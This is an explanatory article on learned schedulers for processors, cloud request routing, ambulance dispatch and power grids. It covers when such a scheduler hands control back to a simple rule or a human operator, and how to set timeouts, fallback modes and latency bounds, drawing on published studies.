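# When a learned scheduler should hand control to a simple rule or a human operator

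## What is a learned scheduler, and what can take over from it?

Scheduling means deciding which of several waiting pieces of work a limited resource serves next, and where. Dispatch means then sending a piece of work to a specific resource. Every scheduler, whether a program or a person, follows a policy, a rule that maps the observed state of the system (what is waiting, busy or broken down) to a decision. People have written most of these rules by hand. A learned scheduler is a trained model whose policy is fitted to data. It can make better decisions than a hand-written rule, but it can also decide late or badly, so a system that depends on it needs another way to decide.

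### Scheduling in four settings

A computer usually has more tasks to run than processor cores to run them on, so its operating system must keep choosing which task gets a core and for how long. Linux by default uses a rule called EEVDF (Earliest Eligible Virtual Deadline First). As *Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) explains, the kernel, the central part of the operating system, tracks each task's processor time, derives a deadline from the task's weight and time slice, and runs the eligible task with the earliest deadline. *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces EEVDF with a learned scheduler on a server that runs short cloud functions. The model chooses which core each new function queues on, how long a function may run before the system interrupts it, and which cores receive work moved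 from overfull queues. Interrupting long functions lets short ones start sooner, but an interrupted function takes longer to finish, and the customer pays for that time. The scheduler collects arrivals over short windows, such as 20 milliseconds, and places them as a batch, because running the model separately for each one would add too much overhead.

A cloud load balancer chooses a server, or a group of servers, for each incoming request. Google's DLB does this for the company's Gemini models and thousands of other services. Balseiro, Wydrowski and colleagues (2026) report in *DLB* that some of its requests take milliseconds and others several minutes, so the number of requests in flight (queued or running) can be a poor guide to the wait. DLB therefore fits a curve for each group of servers that relates this count to the expected response time. Its routers can use these curves to pick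 the group likely to respond soonest.

In an ambulance control room, decisions are slower and the stakes are more obvious. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) explains that a call-taker asks scripted questions and classifies the emergency. The dispatcher then either chooses a suitable ambulance to send or places the call in a queue. When a crew finishes, the dispatcher must also decide whether to send it to a waiting call or to a station, and which station. These decisions are difficult because an ambulance sent now is unavailable for the next call, which nobody can foresee.

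Power grid operators face a similar problem with generators. They decide which ones will run over the coming hours or days (unit commitment) and how much each will produce (economic dispatch). *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) describes a model that predicts which generators will be on or off over 72 hours in a test system with 51 thermal units, as well as hydro plants and batteries. For decisions closer to real time, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) uses a policy that takes current demand and the generators' previous output at each interval, then sets new output and voltage levels. The policy is trained with rewards for low cost and penalties for breaching the network's operating limits.

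### Learned policies and heuristics

A heuristic is a simple hand-written rule, such as sending each request to the shortest queue. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, note that ambulance dispatchers mainly use such rules, for example always sending the closest available vehicle. Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, and it takes almost no time to apply. A learned policy is a function with many numerical parameters that are set by training. It can combine far more inputs and allow for what may happen later, but it is hard to tell why it made a particular decision.

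Many of these policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a real or simulated system, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward over time. It seeks the policy that maximises the expected sum of γᵗrₜ over all steps t, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Because the sum covers many steps, training can favour a decision that brings a slightly lower reward now but leaves the queues in a better state later.

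Other learned schedulers train on past outcomes. *Predicted-Latency Based Scheduling for LLMs* describes a model that Mitra, Braun and colleagues built at Google. It predicts how long a language-model request would take on each candidate server, given the prompt's length and the server's state, and it retrains continuously on recent traffic. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer computed the ambulance assignments that would have been best given full information about the calls, and trained their model to imitate them.

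The case for learned schedulers is that a fixed rule suits only some workloads. SIGOPS's *LDOS*, an article by a group of US universities working on a learning-based operating system, argues that heuristics encode assumptions about workloads and hardware that no longer hold. Sysman and colleagues tested two fixed policies that each did well on one workload and badly on another. The first gave every task a long turn of 20 milliseconds, which nearly doubled Linux's default throughput on heavy computation. When a database shared the processor with background jobs, the same policy raised the response time that only the slowest 1 in 100 requests exceed from 18 milliseconds to 4.4 seconds. The second policy let newly woken tasks jump the queue, which cut that response time to 4.3 milliseconds but left throughput on the heavy computation 41% below the default.

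The learned schedulers of 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they let the model decide. In some, the model makes the scheduling decision itself. In others, it only supplies a prediction to a written rule or adjusts the settings of an existing scheduler. An example of the last kind is the Huawei model in *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which tunes the weights a cluster scheduler uses to rank machines. In simulation, it improved performance by an average of 33% over fixed weights. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), the model proposes actions and a fixed safety check screens them.

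| Source | What the learned or AI-made part does | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Chooses cores, time slices and task moves | Test server with real workload traces |
| Sysman and colleagues | An AI agent writes the policy once; ordinary software tunes it as it runs | Laboratory tests |
| Balseiro and colleagues | Predicts response times for a written routing rule | Google production since November 2024 |
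| Mitra and colleagues | Predicts response times for a written routing rule | Google's Vertex AI clusters |
| Asenov and colleagues | Sets the weights of an existing scheduler | Simulation |
| Rautenstrauß and Schiffer | Sets the inputs of an optimiser that assigns ambulances | Computer study with San Francisco emergency calls |
| Malik | Proposes grid actions to a safety check | Simulated power grid |

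In both production systems in the table, a model makes predictions and a written rule makes the choice. This fits what Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*: after more than a decade of research, reinforcement learning has not reached production at scale for running distributed services. They also warn that published gains depend heavily on what the learned system is compared with. When measurements arrived late, one learned autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a service, beat a basic threshold rule by 965 cost units but beat a controller closer to what operators use by only 23. The gains in production are smaller than some simulated ones, but they are solid. When Google moved 68 services to DLB, median response time fell by about 17%. For ambulances, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's reduction of up to 30% in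 mean response time comes from a computer study and has not been tested in a real control room.

### Four reasons for reverting

A fallback mode is the way a system makes decisions when the learned policy is not in control. A trigger is the condition that switches the system from one mode to another. Many triggers are possible, but they are based on four reasons for taking a decision away from the model.

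1. No decision in time. The model may have crashed, or it may simply be slow. Mitra and colleagues loaded their predictor with 10,000 requests a second, each needing a prediction for 100 servers. The average answer took about 48 milliseconds, but the slowest 1 in 1,000 took about 189 or more. A system that waits for every answer inherits those delays.

2. A decision that breaks a rule. The answer arrives, but the system cannot or must not carry it out. Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, give the example of a model that assigns a task to a part of the machine that does not exist. On a power grid, the equivalent is an action that would overload a line. Malik's safety check simulates the effect of each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones.

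3. Inputs unlike the training data, or out-of-distribution inputs. Here the decision can look perfectly ordinary, so inspecting it may reveal nothing. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), the controller of a local power network computes a score for the model's uncertainty about the current state and the action it proposes. Above a set threshold, a conservative optimiser makes the decision.

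4. Poor results over a period. Each decision is punctual and legal, the inputs look familiar, and the service still gets worse. In the slides for their talk, Saxena and colleagues work through a model that predicts whether a storage device will respond quickly. Once a second the system checks how often the model wrongly promised a fast response, and if the share exceeds 5%, the kernel goes back to its default policy. (They reserve the word "trigger" for the timer that starts the check.)

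The reasons for handing over control differ in when the evidence appears. A time limit, a rule check or a comparison with the training data can stop a decision before it takes effect. Poor results appear only after some work has already suffered, and no single decision may be at fault, so the policy has to be removed for a while. The other reasons often call for a smaller intervention. For example, *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) adds simple threshold rules that correct a learned controller's action in risky states, such as a badly uneven load, and otherwise leave the controller alone.

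### What can take over

Four modes can take over from the learned policy. Each mode listed below tends to take longer or disrupt the service more than the one before it, although a system may skip some of them.

The quickest fallback is to reuse the last valid plan. Google's older load balancer does this routinely. A central optimiser computes what share of traffic each group of servers should get, and traffic follows those shares until the next update, tens of seconds later. If an update fails to arrive, traffic can keep following the old shares. Reuse takes no computing time, and the plan has already passed whatever checks the system applies. But the plan may be out of date. Balseiro and colleagues point out that load can change much faster than the old balancer's cycle. Reuse also works only where a plan covers future work, as traffic shares do for requests that have not arrived yet. It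 would not help send an ambulance to a new caller, because earlier assignments cover only earlier calls.

A heuristic can handle new work because it relies on the present state. Saxena and colleagues observe that most existing operating-system policies depend on so little history that they can often start deciding immediately. The predictor of Mitra and colleagues is part of llm-d, a software project for serving language models. According to llm-d's *Latency Predictor*, if the predictor fails, llm-d keeps routing requests using a score based on queue length, memory use and the match with cached text, so routing becomes cruder but no traffic is dropped. DLB also has a fallback rule, which compares the number of requests in flight on each server. Google uses this rule for newly added services, and errors in response-time estimates cannot affect it because it doesn't use them.

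Falling back on a heuristic can slow responses. In a test modelled on Google's production traffic, Mitra and colleagues measured a median response time of 9.1 seconds with the predictor, 13.4 seconds with a heuristic tuned for that traffic, and 16.4 seconds with the same heuristic untuned. Simple rules can also fail outright. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) tested a rule that fills each hour's demand from the cheapest running generators. Even with schedules from a conventional optimiser, the rule met every requirement in only 80% of cases, because it could not raise output ahead of a steep climb in demand. A version with a four-hour lookahead met every requirement in all cases.

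When no available decision is good enough, the system can enter a restricted safe state, where it delays or refuses some work. An ambulance service does this when it queues less urgent calls to keep its last few vehicles free. Google Cloud's *Use predicted latency-based routing with GKE Inference Gateway* describes a feature that rejects low-priority requests when no server is likely to meet their time limit. That feature relies on the predictor, so it doesn't help when the predictor is down. Saxena and colleagues would lower the priority of tasks or end them only if returning to the existing policy is not feasible. A system can enter the safe state at once, but how long it can stay there depends on the work. A minor injury may wait many minutes, while Saxena and colleagues suggest that a task that is ready to run should wait at most 100 milliseconds. Electricity demand can hardly be delayed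 at all, and refusing it means cutting customers off.

Operator control, in which a person makes the decisions, is the slowest mode. The takeover time is how long the operator needs to notice the handover, understand the situation and act. An ambulance service has time for this, since sending a vehicle within a minute or two counts as immediate, but a processor scheduler that places a batch every 20 milliseconds would get through 3,000 batches in one minute. In return, a person can use knowledge that never reached the model's inputs and can take responsibility for the decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that human operators still bear the ultimate responsibility for safety in air traffic management. It also describes a power grid assistant that alerts operators in advance when its confidence in an action is low, so that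 part of the takeover time passes before they have to act.

### Automatic fallback and operator override

An automatic fallback takes effect without anyone having to approve it. Linux has one for custom processor schedulers, whether learned or not. *MorphSched* (2026) explains that the kernel can reject an invalid scheduler before it starts and remove a running one that leaves tasks stalled. Sysman and colleagues add that the default scheduler then takes over.

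An operator overrides a learned scheduler by replacing or vetoing a decision, or by suspending the scheduler altogether. An override is an act, whereas operator control is a mode in which the operator does the scheduling. For example, a dispatcher who switches off the model and lets the closest-ambulance rule run has overridden the scheduler without taking over its work. Operators can therefore override systems that are far too fast to schedule by hand, as when an engineer turns off the policy that places tasks on a processor.

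Operators can also approve or veto decisions while the model stays in charge, and the choice between the two matters most when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator must approve each decision before the system acts, a busy operator holds up the work, and every decision takes at least as long as the operator's response. If the system acts first and the operator can cancel or reverse the decision, an inattentive operator lets mistakes through. A veto is worth having only if the action stays reversible for longer than the takeover time. Ambulance dispatch often meets that condition because a control room can redirect a vehicle that is still on its way, as Guigues and colleagues note. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) sets a similar condition for critical infrastructure in general: more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in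 time, and where they keep authority over the decisions with the gravest consequences.

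## How long can the system wait for the learned policy?

A system that relies on a learned policy needs a latency bound, the longest time it will wait for the policy's decision before acting without it. To set the bound, a designer takes the last moment when a decision is still useful and subtracts the time for everything that must happen after the system stops waiting, including running the fallback. The bound therefore depends on the work and the fallback, not on the model's speed.

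### Working back from the deadline

Once the system gives up, the fallback has to produce a decision, the system has to switch over to it, and the decision has to reach the resource that will carry it out. Clocks on different machines also disagree slightly and measurements contain errors, so the designer keeps a margin. Let D be the deadline, s the sending time, h the worst-case run time of the fallback, w the switching time and m the margin. The latest safe timeout is then

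T = D − s − h − w − m

Suppose a decision is due within 100 milliseconds (ms). Sending it takes 5 ms, switching to the heuristic takes 2 ms, running the heuristic takes at most 3 ms, and the margin is 5 ms. The timeout for the learned policy is 100 − 5 − 2 − 3 − 5 = 85 ms.

How often the system times out depends on how quickly the model answers. Suppose 99% of its answers arrive within 60 ms and 99.9% within 120 ms. With a timeout of 85 ms, between 0.1% and 1% of answers come too late. At 1,000 decisions a second, that means between 1 and 10 timeouts a second, or at least 86,400 a day. The fallback is then part of normal operation, so its quality constantly affects the service.

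If the heuristic runs in parallel with the model, its answer is ready when the timeout expires, so its run time no longer needs to be subtracted. The limit moves to 100 − 5 − 2 − 5 = 88 ms. The heuristic can start as late as 85 ms, which lets it use a recent view of the system. It needs spare computing capacity, since sharing a processor with the model may slow both. The gain here is small. If the late answers were spread evenly between 60 and 120 ms, the extra 3 ms would let about one more of the model's decisions arrive in time every two seconds. Running in parallel helps more when the fallback is slow.

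The wait has to be timed from when the request arrives, even if the model starts work on it later. *EdgeServing* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a graphics processor (GPU) that several neural networks share. Its scheduler adds the time the oldest request has already waited to the expected run time, and picks a configuration only if the sum stays within the deadline. A timer that started when the model did would leave out the time spent in the queue, which is longest when the system is busiest.

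### Why an average is no use

Tail latency, the response time of the slowest small share of decisions, is a more useful figure than average speed, because two models with the same average can time out at very different rates. Suppose one model takes 30 ms for every decision, while another takes 20 ms for 95% of its decisions and 220 ms for the remaining 5%, which also averages 30 ms. With a timeout of 85 ms and 1,000 decisions a second, the first model never times out and the second times out 50 times a second.

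Tail latency matters more when a job depends on many decisions. If each decision independently has a 0.5% chance of timing out, a job that needs 100 decisions has a 39% chance of at least one timeout.

In practice timeouts are rarely independent, because heavy load slows the model just when it has the most tasks to schedule. *TempoNet* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned scheduler that uses a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to score every waiting task and run those with the highest scores. On embedded processors its median decision time was 105 microseconds (µs) for 64 tasks, 185 µs for 200 and 375 µs for 600. In a stress test with 600 active tasks, an average load of 125% of capacity and repeated bursts of short, urgent tasks, just under 2% of decisions during the bursts took about 1.2 ms, more than three times the median.

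The network normally saves time by comparing each task with only a selection of the others, but in a burst so many tasks qualified for comparison that the saving disappeared and some decisions slowed. Fu and colleagues halved the selection whenever more than 30% of tasks had almost no time to spare, and gave tasks with distant deadlines a small bonus. These changes cut the share of slow decisions to 0.1%. Judged by the median decision times alone, a limit of 1 ms would have seemed generous.

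Even a good percentile describes only the measured runs. An estimate of the 99.9th percentile from 1,000 runs is also unreliable, because only one run lies beyond it. A worst-case bound covers every run that can occur, including runs with the largest input, an empty cache and interference from other programs. Engineers derive this bound by analysing the code and the hardware, and it is usually well above typical run times.

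In the latency bound, a percentile is enough for the model, because the timeout cuts off slow runs and the percentile only predicts how often that will happen. For the fallback, h has to be a true upper bound, because nothing takes over if the fallback is late. *Optimal Synthesis of IDK-Cascades* (Baruah, Burns and Wu, 2021) makes a similar distinction for chains of classifiers. Where the deadline is a safety requirement, it treats the worst-case run times as safety-critical too, whereas a wrong estimate of how often a classifier succeeds only makes the system slower.

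Recorded run times can help forecast how long a model will take, but they don't set an upper bound. *TIP-Search* (Wang, 2025) selects among models that predict market prices and proves that every task meets its deadline as long as one model is fast enough. The proof treats each model's run time as fixed, but the scheduler uses averages recorded under warmed-up conditions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a run that takes longer than the recorded average. Cao and colleagues also rely on recorded run times, but they make those times steadier by letting the GPU process only one batch at a time. Models that run side by side compete for memory and caches in ways that are hard to predict. With one batch at a time, repeated runs of the same configuration varied by less than 3%, which makes a recorded time a good forecast, though still not a bound.

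### What a badly set timeout costs

A timeout that is too short discards good decisions and wastes the computing time already spent on them. If the system in the worked example timed out at 60 ms, it would use the heuristic 10 times a second, including for decisions the model would have delivered by 85 ms. The harm depends on how much worse the heuristic is than the model. In Google's routing test, described above, even the tuned heuristic made the median response time nearly 50% longer, so needless fallbacks there would do considerable harm.

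If the timeout is too long, the fallback decision can arrive after the deadline. With a 95 ms timeout, the heuristic could finish at 98 ms, the switch at 100 ms, and the decision could reach its destination at 105 ms. Under these worst-case delays, the system would miss the deadline every time it used the fallback.

An answer can meet the deadline and still be out of date, because the system keeps changing while the model runs. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a study of AI agents in real-time games, measures this delay as action age, the time from observing the situation to applying the action, and notes that a safe action can become unsafe in the meantime. At 1,000 decisions a second, an answer that takes 84 ms arrives before the timeout, but the system has made about 84 other decisions since the model read the queue lengths, and the server it picked may no longer be the least busy.

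For this reason, T is the latest permissible timeout, but the best one may be earlier. Waiting one more millisecond is worth it only if the chance that the learned policy's answer arrives in that millisecond, multiplied by its advantage over the heuristic's answer, exceeds the loss from acting a millisecond later. The system can wait until T if the state changes slowly, but it should probably stop well before T if queues change completely within 50 ms.

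### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Anytime algorithms, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s, produce a usable answer almost at once and keep improving it for as long as they run. A system can interrupt such an algorithm at the deadline and take the best answer so far. It can also stop the algorithm earlier, once the expected improvement is worth less than the extra computing time.

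Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trained a small network to decide how long to compute in games that do not pause. Their planner is a tree search, which simulates possible sequences of moves and makes better choices when it simulates more sequences. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the network gives the search between one and four frames, each lasting roughly a ninth of a second. Until the search finishes, a reflex policy that needs about 2 ms supplies a move in every frame. The search includes those reflex moves in its simulations, so it plans for the position in which its own move will take effect.

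The learned choice of thinking time did better than any fixed thinking time in these games and in timed versions of Hex and Go. Choosing takes time too, but one pass through the small network takes far less time than a search. A scheduler could similarly let a heuristic act at every step while a slow planner revises the decisions. This only suits work in which a later decision can correct an earlier one, such as setting traffic shares, and not placing jobs that are hard to move once they have started.

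An ordinary neural network gives no answer until its last layer has run. Designers can let it answer sooner by adding early exits, small output stages attached to intermediate layers. In EdgeServing, the scheduler chooses the deepest exit whose expected run time fits into the time left. Exiting early can greatly reduce accuracy. Cao and colleagues tested an image-recognition network, ResNet152, whose full run took 6 to 8 times as long as a run to the first exit. On a test with 100 categories, its accuracy was 78.0% after a full run, 47.4% at the third exit, 17.2% at the second and 7.3% at the first. They did little tuning, so better early exits are probably possible, but a system with these exits would do better to call a heuristic than to use the first one.

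Depth mattered much less for TempoNet. Fu and colleagues trained versions with different numbers of layers and measured how many tasks met their deadlines:

| Layers in TempoNet | Deadlines met | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2% | 0.42 ms |
| 2 | 85.0% | 0.51 ms |
| 3 | 86.1% | 0.71 ms |
| 4 | 85.7% | 0.94 ms |

The second layer adds little delay and is clearly worth having. The third adds about one percentage point but takes another 0.2 ms, and the fourth adds only delay. There was a similar trade-off in the step that assigns the chosen tasks to cores, where a more thorough method raised the share of critical tasks finished on time from 90.1% to 90.6% but doubled the decision time. Using a smaller model is often the simplest way to avoid late answers.

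Fu and colleagues found that a rule with two terms made the same choice as TempoNet in 91% of decisions. One term measures how little time a task has to spare, and the other how little work it has left. Such a rule would be an obvious candidate for the fallback, although the remaining 9% may include the decisions for which TempoNet is most useful.

### Choosing between schedulers in advance

Another approach is to decide, before a task is ready, whether to schedule it slowly and carefully. *DAS* (Goksoy, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2021) applies this to chips that process radar and wireless signals. The specialised circuits on these chips finish some tasks in nanoseconds, so a conventional scheduler can take far longer to schedule a task than the circuit takes to run it.

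DAS has two schedulers. The fast one is a table that lists the most energy-efficient processor for each known type of task, and a lookup takes 6 ns. The slow one, a heuristic called earliest task first, computes when each waiting task would finish on each processor and picks the task and processor with the earliest finish time. Its computation grows with the square of the number of waiting tasks, so a worst-case time for it holds only up to a stated queue length.

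Only the choice between the schedulers is learned. A small decision tree selects a scheduler for the next task based on the incoming data rate and how soon one group of processor cores will be free. The tree takes 13 ns to run, about twice as long as the table lookup. DAS therefore runs it in the background each time the system refreshes its measurements, so the selection is already made when the task becomes ready and adds no delay.

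To train the tree, Goksoy and colleagues ran each workload twice. In the first run, both schedulers made every decision and the chip followed the fast one. Where the two agreed, the fast scheduler gave the same answer sooner, so the researchers labelled the decision "fast". In the second run, the chip followed the slow scheduler. If this gave better overall results than the first run, they labelled every decision on which the schedulers had disagreed "slow", and otherwise "fast". Giving all the disputed decisions in a run the same label is crude, but judging each one separately would have meant tracing its effect on everything that followed.

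The resulting tree classified about 85% of decisions correctly. In simulation, DAS used the table for every decision at the lowest data rate and the slow scheduler for 95% of decisions at the highest. It ran 1.29 times as fast as the slow scheduler alone when data rates were low, and 1.28 times as fast as the table alone when workloads became more complex. Its execution times were on average 13% shorter than those of a simple rule that switched at a fixed data rate. Under heavy load, the average scheduling time was 65 ns.

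A wrong choice in DAS delays the task by a few nanoseconds or gives it a poorer placement, and the task still gets scheduled. But choosing the scheduler in advance does not help if the slow one stalls, so a system whose slow scheduler has an unpredictable run time still needs a timeout.

### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

DAS selects a scheduler based on the general state of the system, while a cascade adjusts the amount of computing to each input. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the servers that could take a request. *IDK Cascades* (2017) proposed adding an extra output, "I don't know" (IDK), which the classifier returns when its confidence is below a set threshold. The system runs a fast classifier first and calls a slower one only after an IDK. The last classifier must always give an answer. It can be a large model or, as the paper suggests,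 a human expert, provided that the person's takeover time fits within the deadline.

Baruah and colleagues turn the design of a cascade into an optimisation problem. Each classifier i has a worst-case run time dᵢ and a probability pᵢ of giving a real answer. The designer chooses which classifiers to run, and in which order, so as to minimise the expected time

E = d₁ + (1 − p₁)d₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)d₃ + …

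where the last classifier has p = 1. If there is a hard deadline D, the run times must also satisfy d₁ + d₂ + … ≤ D, because a difficult input may pass through the whole cascade.

In the simplest example, classifier Z takes 10 ms and always answers, while classifier A takes 5 ms and answers 60% of the time. (The source doesn't specify a time unit, so milliseconds are used here for illustration.) Running A first, and Z only when A doesn't answer, takes 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 ms on average, compared with 10 ms for Z alone, but it raises the worst case from 10 to 15 ms. In general, running another classifier before Z saves time on average only if that classifier's run time is less than p times Z's, where p is the probability that it answers. A meets this condition because 5 is less than 0.6 × 10.

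Baruah and colleagues then add classifier B, which takes 3 ms and answers 20% of the time, and classifier C, which takes 6 ms and answers 75% of the time. The best cascade now depends on the deadline:

| Hard deadline | Best cascade | Average time | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 ms or more | C, then A, then Z | 8.25 ms | 21 ms |
| 16 to under 21 ms | C, then Z | 8.5 ms | 16 ms |
| 15 to under 16 ms | A, then Z | 9 ms | 15 ms |
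| 10 to under 15 ms | Z alone | 10 ms | 10 ms |

B never appears, even though it is the fastest. Without a deadline, the best order is by increasing d/p, stopping at Z. The ratios are 8 for C, 8.3 for A, 10 for Z and 15 for B, so B would come after Z. The table also shows that the cascade gains little when time is short. With a deadline under 15 ms, neither A nor C fits before Z. B fits if the deadline is at least 13 ms, but running it first would raise the average to 11 ms.

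The formula multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the classifiers fail independently, but real classifiers tend to fail on the same inputs. If A failed on every input that C failed on, the three-stage cascade would average 9.75 ms and the designer should drop A. The method also assumes that confident answers are correct. If a fast classifier is confident but wrong, the cascade stops and the better model after it never runs on that input.

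### Policies that act on old information

Most reinforcement learning ignores the waiting time altogether, because the simulated environment stands still while the policy computes its next action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, analyse what happens when it keeps moving. They compare the policy with an ideal one that acts perfectly at every step, and split the lost reward into three parts:

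total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

The loss from learning comes from exploring and would occur even in an environment that waits for each action. The loss from inaction occurs when the policy has no action ready and the system uses a preset default instead. The loss from delay occurs because each action is based on an older state.

If the environment moves every τ_M seconds and the policy acts every τ_I seconds, the default acts in a fraction (τ_I − τ_M)/τ_I of steps. For example, a game at 60 frames a second moves about every 17 ms, so a policy that needs 100 ms per action leaves five of every six frames to the default. Further training cannot remove the resulting loss.

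A slow policy can act more often if extra hardware runs several copies of it with staggered starting times, as Riemer and colleagues do. Six copies that start 17 ms apart deliver an action for every frame, although each action is still based on a view that is 100 ms old. One version of the method spaces the copies according to the longest run time seen so far, which keeps the actions regular but needs more copies when some runs are much slower than the rest. Another uses the average run time, which needs fewer copies but produces irregular gaps between actions. In both versions, the number of copies grows in proportion to the run time.

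Staggered copies of a policy were tested on simulated real-time versions of Game Boy and Atari games. In Tetris, where pieces keep falling, policies with a million or more parameters did no better than random play when they ran as a single copy. With staggered copies, even a policy with about a billion parameters scored far higher. Delay still hurt performance, by an amount that depended on the game. Krull is predictable enough that large, slow policies still beat human players. In Boxing, the opponent moves so randomly that an old observation is of little use. For a scheduler, this suggests that extra copies of a slow model help if queues change predictably but do little good if arrivals come in sudden bursts.

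Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the delay itself. A network can work like an assembly line, with each layer starting on a new observation as soon as it has passed on the last one. Five layers that take 10 ms each then produce an action every 10 ms, but each action reflects what the network observed 50 ms ago. Anokin and colleagues add connections that skip layers, so the newest observation can affect the action after 10 ms, having passed through only one layer. The action also still uses the observation from 50 ms ago, which has passed through all five.

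Their best versions reached on average about 79% of the score of a policy with no delay in simulated robot control, 96% in small mazes and 52% in simplified arcade games. They also report that running layers in parallel speeds up computing by 6% to 350%, but the highest figure comes from a network with 100 layers, and the policies they trained had at most five. Their experiments assume that each layer always takes the same time, so they don't measure tail latency. Several earlier methods handle only delays shorter than one time step, but a single decision on a robot with a weak onboard computer can take several time steps (*RT-HCP*, 2025).

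Newer benchmarks can measure how much performance is lost to slow decisions. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) runs the same tasks under three clocks. One advances with the model's actual computing time, one stops while the model computes, and one advances with the amount of text the model generates. The last makes results comparable across machines of different speeds. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) varies the time pressure by changing how often the environment advances. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) adds a comparison with matched latency to separate losses caused by slow decisions from losses caused by bad ones. Its method is useful for schedulers too, because the two problems have different remedies. If a learned scheduler loses its advantage only when the clock runs during computation, it needs faster hardware or a smaller model, and more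 training on the same data will not help.

### From nanoseconds to hours

How long the system can wait depends mainly on how long the scheduled work lasts and how quickly the situation changes. A decision that takes 1 ms adds 10% to a 10 ms task but practically nothing to an hour-long one.

| Setting | Time available for a decision | Largest item to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised chips | Tens of nanoseconds | Almost any computing |
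| Processor cores | Microseconds to a few milliseconds | Switching and the fallback's run time |
| Clusters and request routing | Milliseconds to about a second | Network delay and queues in front of the model |
| Power grid dispatch | Minutes | The fallback's run time |
| Air traffic flow | Tens of minutes to hours | Telling airlines and crews |

On specialised chips, a neural network is too slow to make individual decisions. TempoNet's median time for 600 tasks is 375 µs, almost 6,000 times the 65 ns that DAS needs under heavy load. On ordinary processor cores, a small network can be fast enough, but its slowest decisions must also meet the time limit. Fu and colleagues estimate that TempoNet can handle only about 430 tasks within 1 ms, which seems inconsistent with the median they report for 600.

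Clusters run jobs and requests of very different lengths, so the acceptable delay varies. The slowest predictions in Google's load test reached 189 ms. That delay would be far too long for a request that takes 5 ms, but it is only about 2% of a language-model request that takes nine seconds. A batch job that runs for hours can wait several seconds for a good placement.

In power grids and air traffic, the model's computing time is rarely the obstacle. Many grid operators recompute generator output every five minutes. Suppose the fallback is a conventional optimiser that needs up to 60 seconds, sending the instructions takes 15 seconds, switching takes 5 and the margin is 10. The system can then wait 210 seconds for the learned policy, or 270 if the optimiser runs in parallel. Air traffic flow managers hold flights on the ground when an airport or a region of airspace would otherwise become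 too crowded. A ground delay is useful only before the aircraft departs, and the airline and crew need notice. Most of the time subtracted from the deadline is therefore for communication between people, which a faster model cannot shorten.

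## What happens when no decision arrives?

A timeout works only if some program is still running to act when it expires. If the program that assigns work waits for the model's answer, a stalled model stops that program too, and the fallback never starts. Designers therefore separate the part that acts from the part that predicts. The acting part has its own clock, uses predictions when they arrive, and has a safe action it can take when none do.

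Microsoft's SOL framework applies this separation to learned programs on cloud servers. Linux and Kubernetes (software that runs programs across a cluster of machines) face a related problem because both let outside code take part in scheduling and must keep working when that code fails, whether it contains a learned model or a hand-written rule.

### How SOL separates prediction from action

A cloud server runs many small management programs, called agents, alongside its customers' work. In *SOL*, Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues (2022) counted 77 agents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and judged that 35% could benefit from a model that learns on the server itself. Agents get little computing time. One that looks for faults may be limited to 1% of the processor, and customers' work takes priority over it. A model inside an agent is therefore likely to stall when the server is busiest.

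SOL runs each agent as two loops in separate threads, so one can continue while the other waits. The model loop collects data, trains the model and puts predictions in a queue. The actuator loop takes predictions from the queue and changes the server's settings, such as which customer gets a processor core. The actuator loop does much less computing, so it can usually keep running when the model loop cannot.

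The model loop first checks each reading with a test the developer wrote. The test can be a simple range check. For example, a processor cannot complete fewer than zero instructions a second, or more than its top speed allows. SOL discards readings that fail, because a model often keeps learning from faulty data without any error message. If enough valid readings arrive within a time limit, SOL updates the model and computes a prediction. Otherwise, it ends the round early and sends the actuator a default prediction from a cautious heuristic.

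Every prediction has an expiry time. A forecast of how many cores a customer will need in the next 25 ms is useless a second later. SOL compares timestamps at several points in the loop to detect predictions that went out of date while the agent was waiting for the processor. Default predictions expire too, because the heuristic that produces them also relies on recent readings.

SOL periodically checks whether the model is accurate enough. While the model fails this check, SOL sends default predictions instead of the model's. The model keeps learning in the background, so its accuracy may recover.

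The actuator waits for a prediction for at most the maximum actuation delay. If a prediction arrives in time, the actuator uses it at once. If not, SOL runs the same action function with an empty value in place of the prediction, and the developer must specify a safe action for that case. A default prediction would not be enough, because it comes from the model loop and cannot arrive if that loop has stalled.

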